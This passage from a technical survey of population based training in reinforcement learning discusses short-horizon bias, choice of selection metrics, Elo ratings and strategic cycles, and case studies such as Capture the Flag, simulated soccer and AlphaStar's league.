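On the humanoid, the new networks scored 25% lower, and their results varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 4,372 to 8,887. Networks trained on ASHA's schedules also scored 25% lower, even though ASHA never copies weights between networks, so the lack of copying may not explain the drop. Both original results came from the best of many networks, while each new result came from a single network, with no selection to discard unlucky runs. Chebykin and colleagues make a similar point about stability. The experiment therefore shows that a good schedule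 is not enough for reliable reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how much of the original score came from copying weights. A closer test would train eight networks on each schedule and keep the best.

### What a longer horizon costs

FIRE PBT uses the most compute. One ImageNet training run took about 4 core-days on Google's TPU chips, so the 50-worker experiment took about 200 core-days. The 22-worker version performed almost as well using about 88. In both, a substantial share of the workers were evaluators, which contribute to the final network only when their weights pass into a child group.

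Multiple-Frequencies PBT takes no more training steps than PBT with the same number of workers, but it needs a large population. Its longest humanoid runs took about 30 hours on two high-end GPUs. Iterated PBT works with eight workers. Each restart takes only about 80 seconds of CPU time, compared with about 1,300 seconds to train a network for 1% of the budget on the largest image task tested. The main overhead is the training needed to recover after a restart scrambles the weights.

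All three methods reduce the bias, but none removes it. In the two-weight example, copying every 150 steps instead of every 50 would let A survive the first round, because it would lead by 91.8 to 90.9. But a worker that cut its rate at step 150 would win the next round, and the run would end at 98.0, much better than 93.5 but short of 99.4. A comparison avoids the bias completely only if it comes at the end of training, when there is no time left to benefit from copying and PBT has become random search.

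The slowest group in Multiple-Frequencies PBT waits 50 million steps, or 5% of a billion-step run, so it can still discard settings that take longer to pay off. Iterated PBT restarted twice in the example humanoid run that Chebykin and colleagues show, so its interval rose only from 1% to 4% of the budget, well short of the intervals that suited the older methods on that task. FIRE PBT predicts furthest ahead for the time it spends, but only by extrapolating, so it will choose badly wherever fast improvement doesn't lead to a good final result.

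A better search for hyperparameters can make the bias worse. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five versions of PBT and found that those using Bayesian optimisation tended to be greedier than those using random changes. This helped when quick gains also led to better final results and hurt when they didn't. The paper also showed that the Bayesian versions are mathematically guaranteed only to approach the results of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had claimed they would approach those of the best schedule. Wu and colleagues had similarly warned in 2018 that a tuning method that optimises a short-term goal badly may happen to leave the learning rate at a useful value, in which case improving the method would make the trained network worse.

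They also suggested addressing the cause of the bias. Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradients, and some optimisers rescale the weights so that steep and shallow directions become more alike. If either worked well enough, the best setting for the next few steps would also be close to the best for the whole run, and frequent copying would do much less harm. However, the noise has to be reduced in the actual training. When Wu and colleagues removed it only from the short test stretches used by their tuning method, the resulting learning rates were so high that training became unstable.

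## Choosing the metric that decides who survives

Even a score taken at the end of training can lead to the wrong choice of network if it measures the wrong thing. PBT users have to choose both the loss or reward that gradient descent improves and the selection metric used as fitness. These can be the same, but Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT's main purpose as improving weights and hyperparameters together on the metric people actually care about.

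The training objective and the selection metric still have to be correlated, because copying creates no new weights. If workers trained on translation and the experimenter ranked them by how well they played chess, gradient descent would never produce a good chess player, and copying would spread whichever network happened to be least bad. When the two are correlated, gradient descent improves the metric, and copying spreads the networks in which it has improved the metric most.

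Sometimes the training objective can't serve as fitness, because a fair ranking needs a metric that the workers' own hyperparameters can't inflate. If the hyperparameters include the size of each term in the reward, a worker that doubles every term collects twice the reward for the same behaviour, so selecting on reward would spread large terms through the population. A similar problem arises when workers train on different tasks, since the worker with the easiest tasks would collect the most reward.

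Some metrics, such as win rates and Elo ratings, also depend on which opponents are in the population, and a team's score depends on all its members. Selection is simpler when each network is scored on its own.

### Scores that gradient descent can't use

A translation network trains by predicting each word of a human translation from the words before it. BLEU scores the finished translation, and a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of its words, so BLEU has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. PBT beat its baseline by 0.52 BLEU points on the selection sentences and 0.35 on the test sentences. Jaderberg and colleagues report in their appendix that the baseline had already been tuned by a random search over the learning rate and dropout. On the test sentences, the standard settings, trained for as long, scored 21.23, the baseline 22.30 and PBT 22.65, so ordinary hyperparameter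 search seems to account for more of the total improvement than PBT's copying and schedules.

A lower loss needn't mean that an image generator makes better pictures, because the loss also depends on how good its discriminator is at that moment. The Inception score is high when a classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary from picture to picture. Jaderberg and colleagues selected generators using this score from one classifier and reported the score from another, so that PBT would not directly optimise the reported figure.

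Without this precaution, they would have picked networks by the highest standard score that any worker reached during training, which was 7.02 for PBT and 6.48 for the baseline. That would have increased PBT's lead from 0.44 to 0.54. But a second classifier only protects against the quirks of the first. A generator that kept producing the same convincing picture for each category would score well with both.

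### A validation set with forty speakers

In *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition*, Haziza, Rapin and Synnaeve (2020) encountered a more direct form of overfitting. They trained eight speech-recognition networks in parallel for three days, each on 64 GPUs, and compared them in about 160 rounds. PBT tuned dropout and the data augmentation, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the recordings.

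Fitness was the loss on held-out recordings. The standard validation set has only 40 speakers, and Haziza and colleagues found that PBT overfitted to it fairly easily in longer runs. They therefore took 20 men and 20 women out of the training data, with the same number of sentences each, and used their recordings for selection instead. The new set has just as few speakers, so PBT could presumably overfit to it too. But the standard set no longer influenced copying, so it could be used to detect overfitting.

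To see whether the new set was a good substitute, they plotted the loss of checkpoints from the run on it against their loss on the harder part of the standard validation set. The two losses were correlated but on different scales, because the recordings came from different distributions. The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

The difference in scale does no harm, because their copying rule uses only ranks. A network copies a randomly drawn opponent only if it ranks at least 25 percentile points lower among recent checkpoints. A different order among the best networks would do harm, and a plot of a whole run could easily hide it. Both losses fall during training, so they correlate over the whole run even if the best current worker differs between the two sets.

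The final network made errors on 5.18% of words in the harder test recordings, against 5.64% for an earlier network with a similar design. Both used the same kind of language model to help choose words. On the clean recordings, PBT's network did slightly worse, at 2.36% against 2.30%. Without the language model, it did better on both, at 6.19% against 7.01% on the harder recordings and 2.83% against 3.05% on the clean ones. The gain may be larger on the harder recordings partly because the selection set came from that category. PBT's network was also about 10% larger, which may explain some of the gain.

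### Training on a shaped reward and selecting on success

The separation is most useful where success is very rare at first, as with the first soup in Overcooked. Petrenko and colleagues simulated a four-fingered hand on a robot arm, with 23 joints in all, that has to pick up a block from a table and do one of three tasks: hold the block at a given point, throw it into a container that may be out of reach, or move it to a series of positions and angles. The first and third tasks also have two-arm versions, in which one hand has to pass the block to the other. An episode ends after 50 successes in a row or at the first failure, such as dropping the block or running out of time.

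The training reward leads the agent through the task in stages. It gives points for moving the hand closer to the block, then for lifting it, with a bonus at 15 cm, then for moving it towards the target, with a large bonus on arrival. It subtracts a little for fast joint movements. The agent earns points for getting closer only when it beats its closest distance so far, so it gains nothing by hovering near the target or by backing away and approaching again. Points for approaching the target start only after the lift, because otherwise an agent might slide the block to the nearest edge of the table and never risk picking it up.

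Fitness ignores all these stages and is based on N, the number of successes in a row. The holding and reorientation tasks require a precision of 1 cm, which a beginner almost never achieves, so training starts with a tolerance of 7.5 cm. Whenever an agent manages more than three successes in a row, its tolerance shrinks by 10%, and it reaches 1 cm after 20 such steps. Workers with different tolerances can't be compared on N alone, so for a tolerance of ε centimetres the fitness is

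(7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01 N  if ε is above 1
1 + N  if ε equals 1

An agent with 10 successes at 4 cm scores 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. An agent with 3 successes at 3 cm ranks higher, with a score of 0.72, and an agent with 2 successes at 1 cm scores 3.

In each round, the top 30% of workers continue unchanged. The middle 40% keep their weights but get altered hyperparameters, and the bottom 30% copy a random member of the top 30% and then alter what they copied. Each hyperparameter has a 20% chance of changing, by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5 in either direction. The hyperparameters include five sizes in the reward, so selection on success also adjusts the reward that gradient descent works on. These are the values for the best agent in one run of the two-armed reorientation task:

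| Reward term | Initial size | Size after PBT |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand to the block | 50 | 74.8 |
| Lifting the block | 20 | 22.1 |
| Bonus for completing the lift | 300 | 414.4 |
| Moving the block to the target | 200 | 263.5 |
| Bonus for arriving | 1,000 | 1,322.7 |

All five reward terms grew, but the balance among them changed little. Their overall size makes no difference because the training code rescales rewards. However, PBT didn't alter the penalty for fast joint movement. If that penalty stayed fixed, it lost about a quarter of its weight relative to the arrival bonus. The metric doesn't measure how violently the robot moves, so selection did nothing to prevent this. Petrenko and colleagues report that their agents push the robot to its limits in ways that could damage real equipment, although a single run can't show that PBT made this worse.

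PBT with eight workers did substantially better than the best of eight independent runs on all five tasks. On three of them, only PBT got beyond trivial performance. In one-armed reorientation, none of the independent runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. The two-armed agent reached almost 40 successes in a row, and a one-armed agent from a population of 32, trained for twice as long, reached more than 42.

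The best agent in that larger population sometimes put the block back on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which is slower than turning it in the hand but less likely to end in a drop. The metric favours this caution because it counts successes before the first failure and ignores time except for the limit on each attempt. PBT had also raised the discount factor in that population, so later rewards counted for more in training.

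### Ranking agents that play thousands of games

Comparing agents that play many games requires a rule for combining each agent's scores. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain and the games. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is met.

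Each agent trained on its own selection of tasks. A filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for that agent, and PBT tuned the filter's thresholds. Training reward would therefore have reflected the filter as much as the agent's ability, so Stooke and colleagues ranked agents on a shared validation set of 2,900 combinations of terrain and game.

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Here are two made-up agents on three tasks, with each score also given as a share of the best score known for that task:

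| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known score | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| Agent A | 720 (0.90) | 10 (0.10) | 0 (0) |
| Agent B | 360 (0.45) | 40 (0.40) | 0 (0) |

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 243 | 133 | B copies A |
| Average share of the best | 0.33 | 0.28 | B copies A |
| Worst share | 0 | 0 | No copying |
| 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of the shares | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.40 | A copies B |

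The plain average depends almost entirely on task 1, where high scores are possible. Dividing each task's score by the best known score fixes that, but A's strength in one task still hides its near-failure in another. Using the worst score across tasks reveals that failure, but if no agent can do one of the tasks, all agents tie and selection has no basis for choosing between them.

Stooke and colleagues used the percentiles and checked the population every 100 million steps. One agent could replace another only if it scored at least as high at all three percentiles and the sum of its three scores was more than 1% higher. If several pairs qualified, they copied only within the pair with the largest ratio between the sums. They ignored scores above the median so that an expert in fewer than half the games couldn't beat an agent with broader ability. If the rule also compared the top scores,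 A's 0.90 would beat B's 0.45 and neither could replace the other.

The percentiles don't record which tasks an agent is good at. When A copies B, the population loses its only strong player of task 1. The shares also depend on the best known scores, which came from mixtures of agents trained so far. If those agents all played a game badly, a mediocre player would look excellent at it. Stooke and colleagues recalculated the best scores with each new generation of agents, so the standard rose as the agents improved. After five generations, their agent earned at least some reward in every held-out level that humans can solve.

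### When there is no single score

A developer may want two things that conflict and not know in advance how much of one to give up for the other. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, handle this by keeping a range of compromises in the population. One network *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Take four classifiers with these made-up scores for accuracy and fairness:

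| Network | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 85 | 80 |
| R | 80 | 75 |
| S | 70 | 95 |

R ranks last because Q dominates it, while no network dominates P, Q or S. The method ranks those three to keep them spread out. It starts with P, which is best on the first metric, and repeatedly adds the network furthest from those already ranked, so S comes next, then Q. The bottom quarter of the population copies the top quarter, so R copies P.

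In the fairness experiments, the training loss included a penalty for treating men and women differently. PBT tuned the size of that penalty, so each worker trained with its own tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. Selecting on fairness alone produced mostly inaccurate networks. One fairness measure was the difference between the average predictions for the two groups, which is zero for a network that gives everyone the same answer. Adding accuracy as a second metric keeps such a network from dominating an accurate one, though it can still survive as the extreme case of a fair network.

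Dushatskiy and colleagues also tested trade-offs between two kinds of classification error and between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on images altered to fool the network. They used 32 workers and a copying round after every two passes through the data. They scored each population by how much of the space of possible trade-offs its best networks covered. Their method beat random search, PBT on a single metric and PBT on a combined score in every experiment. The combined scores concentrated the search on one part of the trade-off, while ranking by domination spread it more evenly. The developer still has to choose a network from the final set, but can first compare how each one performs on both metrics.

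### Flaws in the metric and flaws in the reward

The speech networks show that copying alone can exploit a metric, since gradient descent never used the 40 validation speakers' data.

Selection can also spread behavior that exploits a bug in the scoring software. Suppose 20 Overcooked workers train on a shaped reward, and fitness is the number of soups served, but the counter adds a soup again whenever a chef puts it down and picks it up near the serving hatch. One worker does this often. It serves five soups per episode but is credited with eight, while the others serve six and are credited with six. The shaped reward gives nothing for the habit, so gradient descent doesn't strengthen it. But this worker ranks first, and a lineage that stays on top takes over a population of 20 in about six rounds. The population then serves five soups per episode instead of six.

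Copying can only spread such a habit once some worker has it, and gradient descent may remove it if the wasted time reduces reward. Changes to hyperparameters can instead strengthen it. A higher entropy cost would make chefs move plates around more at random, and selection on the faulty count would favour that higher setting. Hyperparameters can influence selection even more directly if they affect the evaluation itself, as when Xu and colleagues let PBT alter how randomly their language models answer validation questions.

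An independent metric can also remove workers that exploit the training reward. A worker whose robot hand collected points for approaching the block without ever lifting it would have no successes and would soon copy another worker. If training reward were the fitness measure, that worker might rank first and spread through the population.

Copying can keep such exploits down only if workers don't discover them too often. Suppose an exploit always puts a worker at the bottom of the ranking, and the bottom 20% copy the top 20%. If each clean worker has a 10% chance of discovering the exploit between rounds, each round can remove it from every worker that has it. At 40%, copying can't remove it from all of them, and the share of workers with the exploit settles at about 70% before each round and 50% after it, so a clean worker is still available to return at the end. Above 50%, the clean workers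 eventually disappear, because a round of copying at most doubles their number and more than half of them discover the exploit before the next round. Copying more often would catch exploits sooner, but it would also strengthen the bias towards quick gains.

This protection fails if the reward and the metric share a flaw. A robot hand that exploits an error in the simulated physics could score higher on both, since the same simulator produces the reward and the count of successes. Gradient descent would then reinforce the behavior, and copying would spread it to other networks.

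An experimenter can detect such problems with a third measure that neither gradient descent nor copying uses, provided it doesn't share the flaw. For the robot hand, that could be a test in a different simulator or on a real robot. If fitness keeps rising while the third measure stays flat, selection is probably exploiting the metric, and the experimenter can stop the run and correct the metric. But if the experimenter repeatedly uses the third measure to decide which runs to keep, it becomes another selection metric.

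## Game-playing agents, whose fitness depends on their rivals

The number of successes a robot hand achieves in a row doesn't depend on the other workers, but a game-playing agent's win rate does. When workers play only against each other, each win is another worker's loss, so the population's average win rate stays at 50% throughout training, however much the workers improve. A worker's win rate can also rise while its own play stays the same, because its opponents got worse or because the population now contains more of the kind of opponent it beats.

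### Elo ratings and cycles

To compare workers that have met different opponents, researchers usually turn match results into Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Given ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the formula predicts that player i will win this share of its games against j:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In the Elo system, agent i has an expected score E of 50% against a rival with the same rating, and a lead of 100 points raises E to 64%. After each game, i's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change. With K = 32, the value in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), the winner of a game between equally rated agents gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, so the average rating in a closed population never changes.

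Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In this made-up population of ten workers, the favorite wins 80% of the games in each of those matchups, and every pair of workers plays equally often.

| Style | Workers | Games won against other styles | Elo rating (C set to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 35% | 913 |
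| B | 2 | 65% | 1,087 |
| C | 6 | 50% | 1,000 |

B gets the top rating because C, the style it beats, is so common. Elo predicts that B will beat A in 73% of games, but B wins only 20% of them. A copying rule that uses these ratings makes the A workers copy B. B still beats C, so the C workers copy B as well. The run ends with ten B workers that each win half their games, and the only style that could beat them has disappeared. With equal numbers of each style, all three ratings would be the same, and Elo would predict an even game between any two styles, even though one of them wins 80% of the time.

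*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that the results of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a transitive part, where a ranking makes sense, and a cyclic part. In self-play, an agent trains against its own current version. Because of the cyclic part, such an agent can cycle forever, improving against one opponent while getting worse against another.

Elo can mislead even when no players beat each other in a cycle, because it assumes that rating gaps add up. If A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 60%, Elo predicts that A will beat C in about 69%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in real games, players can often be ranked consistently, but their win rates don't follow this arithmetic.

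One alternative is Nash averaging, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It finds the mixture of agents that no other choice of agents can beat on average, and scores every agent against that mixture. In the example, the mixture is one-third of each style, and the six C workers share C's third, so adding another hundred C workers would not change any agent's score.

### Capture the Flag: an inner and an outer objective

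Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018; published in *Science* in 2019), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used winning as the fitness measure for 30 agents that played a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagged players return to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens and the points they scored, and most games took place on a newly generated map.

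A win or loss at the end of a game is a poor training signal. An agent makes 4,500 decisions per game, and the discount factor γ of 0.99 shrinks a reward by 1% for each step of delay. A reward ten seconds away counts for 22% of its value, and at the start of the game the final result counts for practically nothing. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, a table w with one number for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or seeing the opponents capture it. Training had two levels:

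- **Inner objective:** gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to increase the expected value of Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ), where ρₜ is the event at step t.
- **Outer objective:** PBT adjusts w and the hyperparameters h to increase the probability that the agent's team wins.

Each agent started with 13 rewards whose sizes were drawn at random between 0.1 and 10. The researchers chose only the signs, so that being tagged was a penalty and capturing a flag was a reward.

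For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others of similar skill. The chance of choosing each agent followed a bell curve over the first agent's predicted win rate against it, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of one-sixth. An opponent that the first agent would beat 80% of the time was about a fifth as likely to be chosen as an evenly matched one. This avoided games with predictable results, from which neither side learns much. The system then assigned the four agents to teams at random.

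A team's rating was the sum of its players' ratings. To decide whether an agent should copy another, the system periodically drew a rival for each agent and used the ratings to predict the result of a match between two copies of each. The supplement says that if an agent's estimated win probability was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one. Read literally, this rule would apply even to two equal agents, since each has a 50% chance of winning. The rule makes more sense if the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to an individual rating 74 points higher.

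The loser copied the winner's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward and hyperparameter had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, except the speed of the slower part of the agent's memory, which got a new random value between 5 and 19 steps. If the 5% chance applied to each of the other 20 values separately, a copy changed about one of them on average. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. Agents played about 450,000 games each, so each could change at most about 450 times.

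Fitness came from games with changing teammates, so an agent that cooperated well only with copies of itself would have gained little. Each agent still had its own score, whereas some work on social dilemmas selects reward networks by the return of the whole group.

### What selection favoured, and what the ablations can't show

Gradient descent never changes the internal rewards, so any trend in them comes from copying and random changes. The population's reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often at about the same time.

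Random changes of 20% up or down tend to shrink a value over time, so a doubling suggests selection. However, the published curves show the size of each reward relative to the others, which also rises when other rewards shrink. The agents also copy one another and so share much of their history, which makes 30 agents with the same trend closer to one observation than to 30. Changes in behaviour are even harder to attribute to selection. The agents began following their teammates midway through training and later mostly stopped, which gradient descent could have produced without any copying.

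Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with simpler versions of the method to measure what each part contributed. One of their tests was *fetch*, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Each team was two copies of the same agent, and none of the agents had trained on fetch.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population of 30 with PBT, same rewards | 14 |
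| Population of 30 with PBT, evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| Full agent, which adds a two-speed memory | 37 |
| The game's own scripted bots | 14 |

In the step from 9 to 14, the agent meets 29 other agents instead of itself, its hyperparameters adapt, and weak agents copy strong ones, all at the same time. A population that played the same matches without copying would show how much of the difference came from varied opponents, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

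The step from 14 to 23 has a similar problem. The standard points reward only 6 of the 13 events and punish none, so the evolved rewards started with more information. They also started from 30 random draws, one of which may have been good from the start. The experiment lacks a comparison with a population that keeps its initial random rewards. The largest step, from 23 to 37, comes from the network's design, not selection.

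Agents trained by self-play with only the final result as reward learned nothing. Ratings that included fixed reference players also showed real progress, which ratings within the population alone couldn't have done. The full agents passed strong human players after about 180,000 games, while agents trained by self-play with the standard points as reward levelled off below them.

### The human players

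Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments with the agents, on maps new to both. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time.

Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and reaction time. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the DeepMind article on the final version, also reports that strong human players won 21% of their games against agents trained with a built-in delay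 of 267 milliseconds.

In another test, two professional game testers looked for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against the same pair of agents. The testers could talk to each other. After six hours on one complicated map, they were winning consistently. They had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps, and timed their captures to avoid the agents. When every game used a new map, they couldn't find a winning strategy. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of these games and drew 6.3%.

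The agents' weights stayed fixed during the test, so the agents couldn't change their routes once the testers had learned them. Training would not have penalized predictable routes on a particular map, since the maps kept changing and no rival had hours to study one. PBT selected on win rate against opponents in the population, which predicted results well against strangers but poorly against people who had come to know the agents.

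### Simulated soccer

A year later, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method for two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. Each player had a ball-shaped body with two fixed arms and could accelerate, spin and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each match used four agents chosen uniformly at random from a population of 32.

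An agent copied a randomly drawn rival if its predicted chance of beating that rival was below 47%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 21 points. K, which sets the size of rating updates, was 0.1, so a win against an equal raised a rating by 0.05 points. Two equal agents could drift 21 points apart only if one had about 200 more wins than losses and the other had about 200 more losses than wins. The small K therefore made it unlikely that luck alone would trigger copying, which matters in a game where a single goal decides the result. Agents couldn't copy anyone during their first 2 billion frames of training, or more than once every 400 million frames after that. A copying agent took all the rival's weights but only about half of its hyperparameters, chosen at random.

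PBT tuned the sizes of four rewards and, in some versions, a separate discount factor for each:

| Reward | What happened to it during training |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | Discount factor rose |
| Conceding a goal (penalty) | Size fell towards zero, then rose again near the end |
| Moving the ball towards the opponents' goal | Discount factor rose |
| Running towards the ball | Size soon fell relative to the others; discount factor fell |

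The agents learned to score before they learned to defend. A reward for running towards the ball helped beginners find it, but a team in which both players chase the ball is easy to beat, and selection on match results soon made that reward matter less.

Liu and colleagues ran one experiment three times from different random starts. The entropy cost and the critic's learning rate changed in much the same way in all three runs (the critic is the network that predicts future reward). Liu and colleagues argue that a hyperparameter with little effect on winning would have followed a less consistent path, because its value would mostly depend on the other traits of the agents that had it. Repeating a run is a good way to tell selection from drift, but the Capture the Flag paper doesn't report a comparable test.

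In soccer, adding evolution to the basic agent improved results quickly from 2 billion steps, when copying began. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of copying, but it doesn't separate copied weights from adapted hyperparameters.

No reward mentioned passing, so Liu and colleagues had to find other ways to tell whether the players cooperated. They used four measures:

- **Passes:** The total number of passes stayed flat, but passes over more than 10 metres became much more common and eventually matched long interceptions, which did not increase.
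- **Spacing:** Teammates at first crowded around the ball, then learned to spend more time at least 5 metres apart.
- **Attention to others:** At each step, the researchers replaced one part of what a player observed, such as its teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives and measured how much its action probabilities changed. From about 5 billion steps, the teammate's position affected the player more than either single opponent's.
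- **A staged situation:** A player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on one side. Over 100 trials per side, an agent at 5 billion steps completed 0 and 31 passes. At 80 billion steps it completed 76 and 56, and interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

The staged test is the strongest evidence, because a long pass in an ordinary match could be a lucky kick that a teammate happened to reach. It still doesn't show that selection produced the passing, because the later agent had also received 16 times as much reinforcement learning.

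The soccer players also provide a real example of a cycle. Liu and colleagues played a million matches among ten trained teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B did so in 71.1% against C, and C in 65.3% against A. These figures include draws, so they don't establish a cycle on their own, but Nash averaging gave weight to all three teams, which normally happens only when they form one. Elo ranked B first with 1,084 points and A fifth with 1,016, which implies that B should beat A about 60% of the time, but B won only 40.3% of their games.

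Evolving rewards worked less well when there were more of them. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), extra rewards meant to encourage coordination made the teams worse overall, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The paper suggests that a population of 16 may be too small to tune so many rewards, which fits the poor results of random changes in small populations elsewhere.

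### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues faced cycles on a much larger scale in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army, and most strategies have a counter-strategy. The team's agent, AlphaStar, reached the top league of human players in 2019 (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). It trained in a population, but the published procedure does not copy stronger agents over weaker ones.

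All the agents started from networks trained to imitate human players. Twelve of them then learned for 44 days. As they trained, the system regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, and these formed a league of almost 900 possible opponents. The 12 agents had three different jobs:

- **Main agents** (3, one for each of the game's races) had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players, and 15% against strong past exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat. They never restarted.
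- **Main exploiters** (3) mostly played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Once they beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset them to the imitation network.
- **League exploiters** (6) looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Whenever the system saved a copy of one, there was a 25% chance that it would reset that agent.

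Ordinary PBT would soon undo a reset by making the agent copy another agent. In the league a reset is useful because an exploiter needs only one effective attack, not general strength, and a fresh start makes it more likely to find a different one next time.

Win rates in the league determine whom an agent trains against, not whose weights survive. Playing equally often against every past version is called *fictitious self-play*. It prevents an agent from forgetting old opponents but wastes games on those it always beats. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* instead chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to

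(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. In the earlier cycle, suppose a B agent trains against one frozen player of each style, with p = 2. It wins 20% of games against A, 50% against B and 80% against C. It then plays 69% of its games against A, 27% against B and 4% against C. PBT deleted style A because its rating was low, whereas the league would make B practise against A until it could win.

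Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters in a smaller setting with one map and one race. They compared leagues by relative population performance, which pits the best mixture of players from one league against the best mixture from another. It was 6% for a league of main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiters. Across these three leagues, the main agents' Elo rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824. Adding exploiters presumably also increased the compute used, which may explain part of the gain.

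Another test also showed that Elo can hide a weakness. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of a mix of plain and prioritised self-play. But its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing old opponents.

In the finished league, about 3 million trios that included at least one exploiter formed a cycle, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The comparison is a little unfair because trios that include an exploiter are probably far more numerous. But newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which suggests that they were improving rather than cycling.

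The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them in advance. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't measure how well the agents would perform against people who played them repeatedly. That kind of test exposed the Capture the Flag agents' fixed routes.

### Populations without copying

The DeepMind article on Capture the Flag calls population-based multi-agent learning a foundation of AlphaStar. AlphaStar kept the varied set of opponents, and so has much of the newer work on games and robots. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes population-based methods for games as keeping a pool of earlier policies to train against, and lists fictitious self-play and league training as examples.

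Several recent projects follow this pattern. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which trains agents for competitive Pokémon battles, applies the term "population-based training" to self-play, fictitious play and a related method, double oracle. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) also uses the term. Its drones train against a pool of frozen opponents, face the difficult ones more often, and then join the pool. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses prioritised fictitious self-play, from the AlphaStar line of work.

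Four-legged robots learned soccer in a similar way in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025). Attackers first trained against defenders that moved randomly or chased the ball. When the attackers' score passed a threshold, the system saved a copy of them and switched to training the defenders.

Compute is a likely reason for the change, since a frozen opponent only has to play, while each PBT worker must also train throughout the run. Frozen opponents also remain available when another style becomes popular. However, nothing adjusts the reward sizes and learning rates during the run unless the researchers add another method.

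*PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps more of the original idea of selection, but it has no neural network weights to copy. Language models write programs that play a game, and a new program enters the pool if it wins 60% of its matches against the programs already there. The programs in the pool then play each other, and their Elo ratings determine which ones the system develops further. Because these ratings still come from a closed pool, a program could be chosen for beating a common style of play even if it loses to a rare one.

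## Selecting for individual or group success in social dilemmas

In Capture the Flag, one team's win is the other's loss. In many other situations, the players can all do well or all do badly, yet each one gains by taking more than its share. This is a social dilemma. Overfishing is the usual example, and the game Harvest is a simple version of it. Players walk around a grid collecting apples, which grow back only where other apples remain nearby. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), researchers measured what two players earn per time step when they can also stun each other:

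| | Other player holds back | Other player stuns and grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| **Stun and grab** | 0.9 | 0.06 |

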